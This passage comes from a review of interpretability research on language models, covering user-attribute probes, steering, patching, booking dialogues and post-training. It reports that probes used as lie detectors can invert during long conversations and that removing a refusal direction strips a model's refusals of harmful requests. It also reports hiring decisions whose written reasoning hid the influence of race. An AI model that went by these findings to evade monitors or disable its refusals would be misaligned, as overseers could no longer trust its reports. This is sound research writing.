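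Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to predict that guess in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user of each conversation and used the models' answers as labels, whether or not they were true. They then trained a compression of each hidden state into 128 numbers, so that a copy of the model given only these numbers would give the same answers about the user as the model given the conversation.

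Changing these numbers flipped 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the intended group, compared with 21% for steering on the full hidden state and 13% for a random push of the same size. In Qwen3-8B, the random push flipped 27%, and the learned direction flipped about twice as many. Without the random control, much of the effect in Qwen3-8B would have looked like evidence of a user model.

In Llama, steering one attribute also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve, so Chen and colleagues' assumption that the model represents attributes independently now seems doubtful. These figures cover only the models' answers to questions about the user. But Holmov and colleagues also report that changing a model's guess about the user's intent changed whether it refused the same harmful request. For everyday requests, they give examples such as a changed story or film recommendation,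 which don't show how often such changes happen.

### Stereotyped hints and stated identities

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that synthetic conversations like Chen's convey a user's identity mostly through stereotypes. To separate identity from stereotypes, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, the user states an identity at the start, such as being 16. In others, the user only says hello. In the next six rounds, the user mentions foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral or stereotypical of some group, such as miso soup for Asian people and beer for men.

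The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B with probes trained only on the opening messages, including a "no information" class for users who had stated nothing. This is close to the kind of test needed to address Garg's criticism. A probe trained on people stating their race has never been given miso soup as a clue, and a word classifier trained on the same messages wouldn't have been either. The researchers did not compute the word classifier's score as a baseline, but it would probably be low.

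The stereotypes had a large effect on some readings. When users had not stated their race, the probe on Gemma labelled them Asian in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content and in 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers.

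The effect did appear in answers to indirect questions, for some groups and models. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Llama may have inferred that the user was Asian, or it may have continued the subject of the conversation. The probe's score is ambiguous in the same way, because a direction learned from people saying "I am Asian" may also respond to mentions of Asian food.

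Conversations are more informative when the user states one identity and then mentions things stereotypical of another, because the user has told the model the correct answer. Even then, the probe on Llama assigned users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often in its answers to indirect questions.

Steering could largely undo this. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards the stated identity, it became the most probable one in over 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. Steering too strongly produced answers containing only the group's name. When users had stated no identity, steering towards "no information" led the models to mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. The probe had learned this class from openings such as "Hello,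 I want to ask you some questions." The direction for this class may therefore represent that the user hasn't stated an identity, rather than that the model hasn't guessed one.

### Real conversations and the role of topic

Six stereotypical remarks in a row are unusual, and most real conversations contain weaker clues. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on prompts with explicit clues about the user, then tested them on new prompts of the same kind and on natural conversations. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on the new prompts (measured as F1, on a scale from 0 to 1), but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural conversations, where the labels were the model's own predictions about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations, so the hidden states did contain information about those predictions, but the probes trained on explicit clues detected little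 of it.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used real conversations and what the users reported about themselves. The data came from two collections, of about 8,000 and 26,500 conversations, in which paid participants chatted with language models. A strong model, Kimi K2.6, predicted seven user attributes from each conversation in the smaller collection. It scored higher than always naming the largest group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. For education, it scored 33.0 out of 100, compared with 59.7 for always naming the largest group.

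Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did somewhat better than such baselines in some later layers, but their scores were low. The best were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included and around 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 50. The researchers tested each probe on participants left out of its training data, so it could not score well by recognising a person's style.

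They also added questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of the conversations and compared the models' advice. Some differences between groups were statistically significant, but all were small, as in OpenAI's study of users' names. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the two most distinct groups were about $360 apart on average and never more than $571 apart. Salary recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

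The subject of the conversation was a much better predictor. Discussing luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and discussing a tight budget or a job search led to lower ones. These are the average differences between two users in the salary that Gemma recommended:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

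Two users from the same group who discuss the same topic differ by about $1,500. A different topic adds $173 to $184 to that difference, while a different group adds only $3 to $14, so most of the variation comes from something else about the conversations.

Neplenbroek and colleagues call topic a "proxy" to mean that groups talk about different things and the model responds to those things, not that it infers a user's group from the topic. For instance, younger users discuss job searches more often, and conversations about job searches lead to lower recommended salaries. A gap between age groups can then appear even if the model hasn't inferred anyone's age.

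But topic seems to explain only part of the group differences. When the researchers added it to their statistical models, the small influence of demographic attributes fell by only about 14% on average. The participants may also have revealed less about themselves than people do in private chats, because they were taking part in research and, in the larger collection, most of them started from a prewritten prompt.

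This makes the two studies' results easier to reconcile. Models can form strong guesses about users from stereotyped hints, as *Reading Between the Prompts* found, but a single real conversation often gives them too little information to do so. Chen's study applied its probes to conversations that two language models had filled with such hints on request, so the probes' accuracy is weak evidence of how much a model infers about a typical user.

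### Directions that change during a conversation

A probe can score well above its floor and still become unreliable later in the same conversation. The clearest evidence concerns factuality, which is convenient for such a test because the correct answer to a science question does not depend on what came before it. For *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, researchers at Google DeepMind gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions together with each possible answer. They trained a linear probe to separate the factual answers from the others at the token "Yes" or "No". Their measure is the margin:

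$$\text{margin} = \sum_{i} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right]$$

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question i, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the false one. If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the false answer scores −1, that question adds 4 to the margin. If the two scores swap, it adds −4. A negative total means the probe now tends to label the false answers as factual.

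The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of the real answer. Within three turns the margin had turned negative, as had that of a similar probe for ethics. But the probe might only have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained new probes that also had to work on opposite day, and tested them on two longer conversations.

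In the first conversation, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the second, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both, the margin became negative for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). It stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The chakra conversation is better evidence because there is no agreed answer on machine consciousness, and the researchers had to count the model's denial as factual.

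The model's answers changed too. In the chakra conversation, its accuracy on related questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while on general science questions it fell only from 99% to 95%. The researchers suggest that the model adapts its hidden states to the role it is playing. When they had it play both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as it switched sides. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model presented as fiction, changed the margin very little.

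A developer who uses a fixed probe as a lie detector could easily miss this, because the usual check tests the probe on general questions. In both conversations, the probe would have passed that check while getting the related questions backwards. Steering can fail in the same way. The researchers found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering along that direction made "no" more likely on the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked roughly as intended, so a direction that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

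The study covers only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme, and did not test user attributes. The change was also weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and barely visible in a 4-billion-parameter version. But three participants in Chen's study noticed that the dashboard's picture of them changed often and lost details they had given at the start. The model may no longer have represented those details, or the probes' directions may no longer have corresponded to the same attributes. To find out which, researchers would need to retrain the probes on hidden states from later turns, using users whose attributes they know, and see whether the missing details reappear.

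## Changing internal states to see what a model uses

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in a hidden state, researchers change that information and see whether the output changes. They need this test because information that a probe reads easily may have no effect on the reply. Researchers train the probe to find a property wherever it sits in the hidden state, but the model's later layers have fixed weights and respond to only some of what the state contains. The information may also be at a position that later layers don't attend to when they need it, or be a by-product of some other computation.

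### Blocking, patching and steering

In attention blocking, researchers stop later positions from taking in information from a chosen stretch of text. Self-attention gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model is about to write where a restaurant should be, and gives a weight of 0.6 to "centre", 0.3 to "restaurant" and 0.1 to "please". If researchers block "centre", the other two weights grow to 0.75 and 0.25. The answer could then get worse just because these weights are unusual, so researchers also block a stretch of the same length elsewhere. Only the difference between the two results is evidence that the model was using "centre".

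In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail and copy hidden states from one run into the other. For example, if one prompt asks for a restaurant in the centre and the other asks for one in the north, researchers can copy the state at "north" over the state at "centre". If the model uses this state, it should then search in the north. As a control, researchers patch the state at a neighbouring word instead, or insert random numbers of the same overall size. The two runs can also come from different models, such as a base model and the assistant made from it.

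Steering needs no second prompt. Chen and colleagues applied it to user attributes. The usual control is a random direction of the same length, which Holmov and colleagues used in their tests.

### Keeping several people apart

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that a model can use a piece of information to answer one question but not another. Qwen3-32B read descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits. At the end of each sentence, a probe could identify the current character's trait and also, with high accuracy, the previous character's. The model's hidden state encodes a trait such as "tall" along largely separate directions for the current and previous characters.

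They then tested which tokens' internal states the model uses. They gave it short lists such as "Alice is funny. Bob is cool." and asked it whether anyone in the list was tall. Patching in the states of Alice's tokens from a list in which she was tall shifted the model towards "yes". Patching in the states of Bob's tokens from that list had almost no effect, although they also encode Alice's trait. The same was true when the model had to name the tall character.

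However, the model does use the copy of Alice's trait at Bob's tokens when asked whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits. Changing that copy affected the answer. The researchers used steering to change it because patching would also have copied any conflict the model had already detected.

The same two kinds of representation appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. The model did not have separate directions for the user's and the assistant's characters, though the traits of the user's characters seemed to stay readable for longer.

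Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences in which one word has to carry facts about two people, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food." They had expected to study how models encode both facts at that word, but found that the open models often misread the sentences. Qwen3-32B barely did better than guessing, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly got them right. Most models were nearly perfect when each person had a separate sentence, so the researchers attribute the errors to the difficulty of storing and retrieving two such facts at one word. This is plausible, but they could not look inside the closed models that succeeded, so it is unclear what those models do differently.

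### Where a model keeps the details of a booking

Users of a booking assistant state several requirements and sometimes change them. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck studied how eight instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, handle these requirements. They used MultiWOZ and the larger Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) collection, which covers 45 services. In the MultiWOZ tests, the model reads a conversation and writes a database query, such as a search for a restaurant with the area set to "centre" and the price range to "cheap". A correct query has the right subject, the right set of requirements and the right value for each.

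These are the ranges of the probes' scores on MultiWOZ across the eight models:

| What the probe predicts | Where it reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the request (F1) | Just before the query | 0.926–0.976 |
| Which requirements are active (F1) | Just before the query | 0.752–0.808 |
| Exact value (accuracy) | Where the user stated it | 0.961–0.993 |
| Exact value (accuracy) | Just before the query | 0.182–0.313 |
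| Exact value (accuracy) | After the researchers supply the requirement's name | 0.618–0.942 |

Two of the high scores are unsurprising. Where the user states the value, a probe can read it from the user's words, and it can probably identify the subject from individual words, as GloVe vectors nearly could in Saleh and colleagues' tests. The drop for exact values is more informative. Just before writing the query, the models encode that the user has a requirement about the area, but mostly not which area. The value becomes readable once the word "area" appears, which suggests that the models retrieve it from the earlier turn at that point. Names and times stayed hard to read even then, at least in the smaller Qwen model.

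Dokme and Heck tested whether the models depend on the earlier turn by blocking attention to the words in which the user had stated a value. In each of about 1,190 cases per model, the user had stated the value at least three turns earlier and the assistant had not repeated it. The models gave the correct value in 47.3% to 60.5% of cases without blocking and in 20.2% to 23.9% with it. Blocking equally long stretches of text elsewhere changed the result by less than 1 percentage point. With the value blocked, the probe for active requirements gave the same readings as before about 98% of the time, so the models still encoded that there was a requirement after losing the value.

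Patching confirmed that the content of those hidden states matters. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the position of a value in one conversation with those from a conversation containing a different value. In Qwen-7B, the original value was typically about 65 times as probable as the substitute before patching. Afterward, the substitute was about 80 times as probable as the original. Patching in random numbers, an unrelated value, or the right value in the wrong place weakened the model's preference for the original value but did not reverse it.

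### When the user changes their mind

Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of conversations for each model. The conversations in each pair are identical until the last message, where the user confirms a change in one and cancels it in the other. For example, a user asks for a cheap restaurant in the centre, then decides to make it expensive, and the assistant replies that it has noted this. The user then either confirms the expensive price or goes back to the cheap one.

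The hidden states at "cheap" are the same in both versions, because a token's states depend only on the text up to that point. If the user later changes their mind, the model therefore can't erase "cheap" from its states. It can only add states for "expensive" further on, which the researchers call *append*. Before it searches, it has to *select* the price that now applies, which depends on the user's last message. It then has to *deploy* that price by writing it into the query. A model could select "expensive" correctly and still leave the price out of the query, searching for any restaurant in the centre.

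The researchers blocked attention to the first price and measured the change in the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "cheap" to that of "expensive". Blocking lowered this logarithm by 14.66 on average when the first price still applied, and by 6.31 when the user had replaced it. An outdated price therefore has less influence than a current one, but still a substantial amount. This need not lead to a mistake, since the outdated price can make "cheap" much more probable and still leave it less probable than "expensive".

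On 480 pairs of similar conversations, probes identified which of two values applied 51.0% to 59.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet Llama-70B chose the right value in both conversations for 72% of the pairs. Qwen-7B did so for 3% and mostly chose the same value in both. When the probe was wrong, the three models that did best on the pairs were still right 76% to 82% of the time. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

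Outdated values also cause some of the errors that arise without any intervention. In 6,000 conversations with a simulated user, Qwen-7B searched for the outdated value after 29 of 753 changes. In a similar run, Llama-8B did so after 121 of 884. Blocking the outdated mention corrected 59% of Qwen's errors and 39% of Llama's, while blocking other text corrected 7% to 11%. Blocking the outdated mention also broke 2 of 692 correct queries for Qwen and 9 of 702 for Llama. Developers can't simply use this as a fix, because the researchers needed the right answer to know which mention to block.

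Leaving a requirement out was much more common, and Qwen-7B did this 687 times in 500 conversations. In 197 of these cases, the probe showed the requirement as active and the model did not favour a wrong value for it, so the model seems to have represented the requirement but failed to use it. Adding just the requirement's name to the query led the model to fill in the right value in 93% of these 197 cases. The same prompt worked in 48% of the 230 cases in which the probe had shown the requirement as inactive. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers also supplied the requirement's name when they sorted the cases.

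Dokme and Heck then built a controller that corrects a model's queries. It uses the probe to decide which requirements belong in the query and takes their values from the user's messages. Averaged over five models, it raised the share of fully correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1%, and the share of conversations that met the user's goal from 27.2% to 37.1%. This suggests that the hidden states contained information about the requirements, but the models were not using it. Not all of the gain came from the probe, though, because just deleting the entries that the database does not allow would have raised the share of correct queries to 44.5%.

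### Steering conversational moves

Models also have to select what kind of turn to produce next. In *LATENT-IM*, Avsian, Dokme and colleagues (2026) steered three speech models towards five moves: acknowledging, checking, explaining, asking a question and replying to one. They learned the steering directions from recordings in which one person describes a route to another who has a slightly different map. For each move, they measured how the hidden state changes at the first token of a reply and found the direction that best separates that move from the others.

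In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards questions raised the share of replies that were questions from 5% to 96%, and steering towards explanations raised the share that were explanations from 7% to 70%. Each direction mainly increased the move it targeted, so steering did more than disrupt replies in general. Across three models and three collections of conversations, 60.0% of steered replies made the intended move, compared with 34.4% of unsteered ones. These figures are approximate, because another language model classified the replies and agreed with the majority of human annotators only 73.9% of the time.

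Steering the model to reply to a partner's question worked only 14% of the time, although these replies are among the easiest moves to predict. The direction for replying overlapped too much with the one for acknowledging. Accurate prediction did not guarantee effective steering with Chen and colleagues' reading probes either.

The researchers also found a direction for ending a turn. Adding it shortened replies from an average of 24.9 words to 10.4, and subtracting it lengthened them to 71.3. When they tried to shorten explanations this way, the share of replies that still counted as explanations fell from 76% to 28%. Their final system therefore shortens only moves that are naturally brief.

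### Familiar names and guessing

Interventions on facts have mostly concerned whether a model answers at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs in Gemma 2 that the model recognises a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

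Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each a is the strength of that direction in this hidden state. Most strengths are zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature.

The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In their examples, "Michael Jordan" activates a feature for known names and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates one for unknown names.

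They then steered the 2-billion-parameter chat model on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline to answer almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one case it invented facts about a player who does not exist. As controls, they steered with ten random features. When they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, the model declined much less often. Effects in the 9-billion-parameter version were similar but weaker.

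The features work partly through attention. Some parts of the later layers retrieve facts by attending to the name, and they attend more to known names. The unknown-name feature reduces this attention even for known names, so the model has less access to the facts. The features had much less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes", and strengthening the known-name feature increased this tendency only slightly.

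Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tends to decline to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppress this tendency. This works well for Michael Jordan, about whom the model has learned many facts. The name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also activates these features, so the model may guess even if it lacks the fact the user wants. If this is right, a familiar name could lead a model to guess wrongly, and such errors would be more likely for moderately famous people than for unknown ones.

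*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names. The model declined to answer 316 of them, up from 132 without steering. In 105 of those 316 refusals, up from 43 without steering, it rejected the name or the question's premise, for example by saying that the person or film did not exist. Ferrando and colleagues took their names from a public database of real people and works, so if the 400 questions use the same names, some of these denials were probably false, which would mean that steering a model towards caution can replace one kind of false statement with another.

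*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that steering could suppress declining to answer as easily as induce it, whereas Ferrando and colleagues had found suppressing it much harder. The 2026 paper also warns that a system that declines whenever a name seems unfamiliar would answer fewer questions about obscure people and places.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

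In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants. They used real CVs and changed only the name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. This worked in simple prompts, where the open models' interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points between groups.

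The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Information about Meta, for example, raised the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. The gap remained in the three commercial models when the researchers deleted the remarks about diversity from Meta's careers page text.

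The models' explanations did not reveal this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reasoned before deciding, and changing the name reversed its decision on 63 CVs. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them, so a company that checked only the written reasons would have found nothing wrong.

Karvonen and Marks could change the hidden states only in open models. They found a direction for race and one for gender by comparing average hidden states between groups in a separate set of synthetic prompts. For each direction u, they then moved every hidden state v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

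$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

The term in angle brackets is how far v extends along u. Suppose hidden states for white candidates average 4 along the race direction and those for Black candidates average 2, so the midpoint is 3. A hidden state at 4.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2 moves up by 1, so both end at 3. The rest of the hidden state stays the same.

With this change at every token and layer, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The change even worked when the CVs gave no name but mentioned a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse. The directions came from prompts about other people and other decisions, so this is good evidence that the models had been using a general representation of race. In the simple prompts, which had shown little bias, average interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

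The change also slightly lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The loss was 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. For the first two, this seems an acceptable loss in a hiring tool. But the study covers only two racial groups and two genders, and a model could still treat applicants differently by age, disability or dialect.

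### Side effects and states a model would not reach by itself

Ferrando and colleagues steered with a vector about twice as long as the hidden state they added it to, which produces a state the model is unlikely to reach on its own. The near-total refusal that followed is good evidence of what the unknown-name direction can do, but not of how much it matters in an ordinary conversation. Their test with changed weights is more informative about its ordinary role, because it removes the direction and otherwise lets the model run as usual. *LATENT-IM* also needed strong steering, and its success rate fell when the added vector was twice as long as a typical hidden state.

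Bogdan and Lindsey reduced their steering vectors to a tenth of their original length because stronger ones disrupted the model. When they tried to change what Bob's tokens encoded about Alice, the model started reporting Bob's own trait as unknown. Removing a direction can be just as disruptive. When Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender directions to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers, perhaps because their normal values along those directions are far from zero.

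Researchers can easily miss smaller side effects if they check only the output they meant to change. When Dokme and Heck replaced one value in a booking, their readings of the user's other values also changed in 6% to 9% of cases. The models may have lost track of those values or encoded them slightly differently.

Patching avoids some of these problems because each copied state comes from a real prompt, but the combination may still be one that no text would produce. After Bogdan and Lindsey patched Bob's tokens, the states at Alice's tokens represented her as funny, while those at Bob's tokens represented her as tall. The model's answer matched the states at Alice's tokens. The copy at Bob's tokens may still serve as a backup. To test that, researchers could block attention to Alice's tokens and ask again whether anyone in the list is tall.

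## Comparing models before and after they become assistants

Interventions show what a finished assistant uses, but not when in training the assistant learned it. To find that out, researchers compare the assistant with the base model it was built from. Post-training starts from the base model's weights and keeps its architecture, so any difference between the two models comes from post-training. For a few models, such as the OLMo series, the developers have also released the versions in between.

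### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The common view that post-training adds little knowledge is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Its best-known statement is in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, the paper's word for post-training, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats" to use when interacting with users. On this view, a base model can already continue a text in the style of an encyclopedia, a forum thread or a helpful expert, and post-training teaches it to pick the helpful expert.

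If that is right, a few examples should be enough. The researchers trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 new prompts, crowdworkers rated its answers equal to or better than the other assistant's in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. The model could also hold a coherent conversation, although the 1,000 examples included no dialogues. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data dramatically improved its conversations.

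This is good evidence that a base model needs little training to behave like an assistant. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the comparison did not measure what the model knew before and after that training. The comparison also used 1,000 examples, so it does not show what millions would add. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree.

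*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" precisely. Some supporters of the hypothesis point to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others to how much a good prompt can do without any training. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. The hypothesis is easier to judge for one kind of learning at a time.

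### Facts, truth and refusal

For facts, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", which the model had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They ran the model on the false statement, patched in one hidden state from the true one, and measured

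$$M = \log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

The researchers repeated the patching for every layer and token. A high value means that the patched state carries information the model uses to judge the statement. In both versions of each model, the influential states were at the city name, the country name and the last token. The maps of these values for base and post-trained Llama correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

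The researchers conclude that post-training does not change where a model stores facts. Their correlations somewhat overstate how similar the maps are, because the researchers set the lower half of the values to zero before comparing them, and shared zeros raise a correlation. Also, patching hidden states shows where a fact matters during processing but doesn't identify which weights store it.

Patching hidden states between the two versions is more informative. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that the post-trained model can still use the base model's representations of facts but has also developed new ones, though not necessarily of new facts. The maps also matched for facts taken from the post-training data, but the base model had probably already encountered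 most of those in training. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when developers train a model on facts it has never seen.

The researchers also looked for a truth direction, the average difference between hidden states for true and false statements. Probes trained on the base model's hidden states classified statements from the post-trained Llama models' hidden states about as well as those models' own probes did, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. Steering the post-trained models with the base model's direction was as effective as steering them with their own.

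Post-training seems to keep the base model's representation of truth but largely replace its representation of refusal. Removing the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. Adding the post-trained model's own direction made it refuse harmless requests every time, while adding the base model's direction did so only 8% of the time. It is unclear whether this counts against the hypothesis, which doesn't specify whether deciding which requests to refuse is a matter of format.

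### When the answers get worse

A model could also keep a representation and stop using it properly. Laubrock (2026) tested for this in *Represented but misread* by comparing probe results with the models' answers, using six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The human texts were students' chat messages, local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters, and each kind had AI-written counterparts. The students had never published their messages, so the models could not have memorised them.

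Laubrock scored the answers by their sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". Psychologists use it to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. The usual definition is

$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

Hits are the share of AI texts that the model labels as AI, and false alarms are the share of human texts that it labels as AI. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If one model labels 69% of the AI texts and 31% of the human texts as AI, its d′ is z(0.69) − z(0.31), or 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If a second model labels 84% of the AI texts and 50% of the human texts as AI, its d′ is 1 − 0 = 1. The second model labels texts as AI much more often, but it tells the two kinds apart equally well. Guessing gives a d′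 of 0, and a negative value means that the model labels human texts as AI more often than it does AI texts.

Many of the models gave the same answer to nearly every text, so Laubrock calculated d′ from how strongly they leaned towards "AI" for each text:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUC})$$

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher for "AI" than a randomly chosen human text. An AUC of 76% corresponds to a d′ of 1, as in the example.

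Probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper texts and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, so these scores don't show a deep understanding of authorship. But the models did not use even this easily available information in their answers. Many answers were close to chance, and some were clearly worse than chance.

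Post-training lowered sensitivity (d′) by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. For a model that started at chance, that would reduce the AUC from 50% to about 40%. Sensitivity fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average fall was 0.29 when Laubrock used three wordings of the prompt. Results varied a lot between models and tasks, with Gemma 3 12B dropping from 1.64 to 0.68 on the summaries and OLMo 2 improving slightly on the chat messages. On the summaries, OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released the intermediate versions, got worse during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers.

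After post-training, most of the models took long words, nouns and difficult text in the chat messages as signs of an AI. In this collection, though, the students used more long words than the AI did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing, which is plausible but untested. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt helped most models, but the post-trained ones still did worse than their base models.

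### When the answers get better

Others cannot rerun the authorship tests because Laubrock cannot share the texts. A second test, which used public data, had the opposite result. In that test, the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table gives d′, which can be at most 4.54 in that test.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
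|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In every base model, a probe could detect whether the statement was true. Four of the models still answered poorly, and post-training fixed this. The two Gemma base models are weaker evidence because they gave "True" and "False" little probability compared with other words.

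Laubrock also trained probes on plain statements and applied them to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, these probes got the negated statements backwards, apparently because they detected whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe got them the right way round. The truth direction had therefore changed. Du and colleagues would have missed this change if their six test sets contained few negations, as the sets' names suggest.

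### Where in the model the change happens

The model starts its answer at the last position of the prompt. Information about a text can reach that position directly or through the question that follows the text. Post-training could therefore change how the model represents the text, or what later positions take from that representation and how they use it. Laubrock separated these possibilities by patching hidden states between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus.

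At layer 16 of 32, patching the hidden states for the text between the two models made almost no difference. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43, which did not change when it received the fine-tuned model's states for the text. When it instead received the fine-tuned model's states for the positions after the text, its d′ fell to −0.42. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's states for those later positions raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. By this layer, the two models' representations of the text were interchangeable, but the models differed in how information from the text reached the answer.

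Laubrock tested whether post-training adjusts only the last few layers, where the model turns its hidden states into words. The test used stitching, which means running the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. With 8 base layers below 24 fine-tuned ones, Apertus scored 0.59, at least as well as the base model. With 8 fine-tuned layers below 24 base ones, it scored −0.50. The early layers decided the result, although the last layers came from the other version. This makes sense if the model adds information from the text to its representation of the question layer by layer, since a change in what it adds has to start early. But stitching also has effects of its own, since the −0.50 is well below the −0.04 of the fully fine-tuned model. It therefore shows roughly which weights matter, but doesn't reliably measure how much they matter.

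For negated statements, the important layers were 9 to 16, and post-training also changed how the text was represented. In OLMo 2, giving the base model the fine-tuned model's layer 12 hidden states for the statement alone produced 82% of the improvement. In the other three models that Laubrock tested this way, the peak ranged from 19% to 45%. The claim that post-training only changes how a model reads out what it represents is therefore fair for authorship in OLMo 2 but too simple elsewhere.

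Researchers have also compared the two versions of a model with crosscoders. The sparse autoencoder that Ferrando and colleagues used describes the hidden states of one model as a sum of a few directions. A crosscoder does this for both versions at once:
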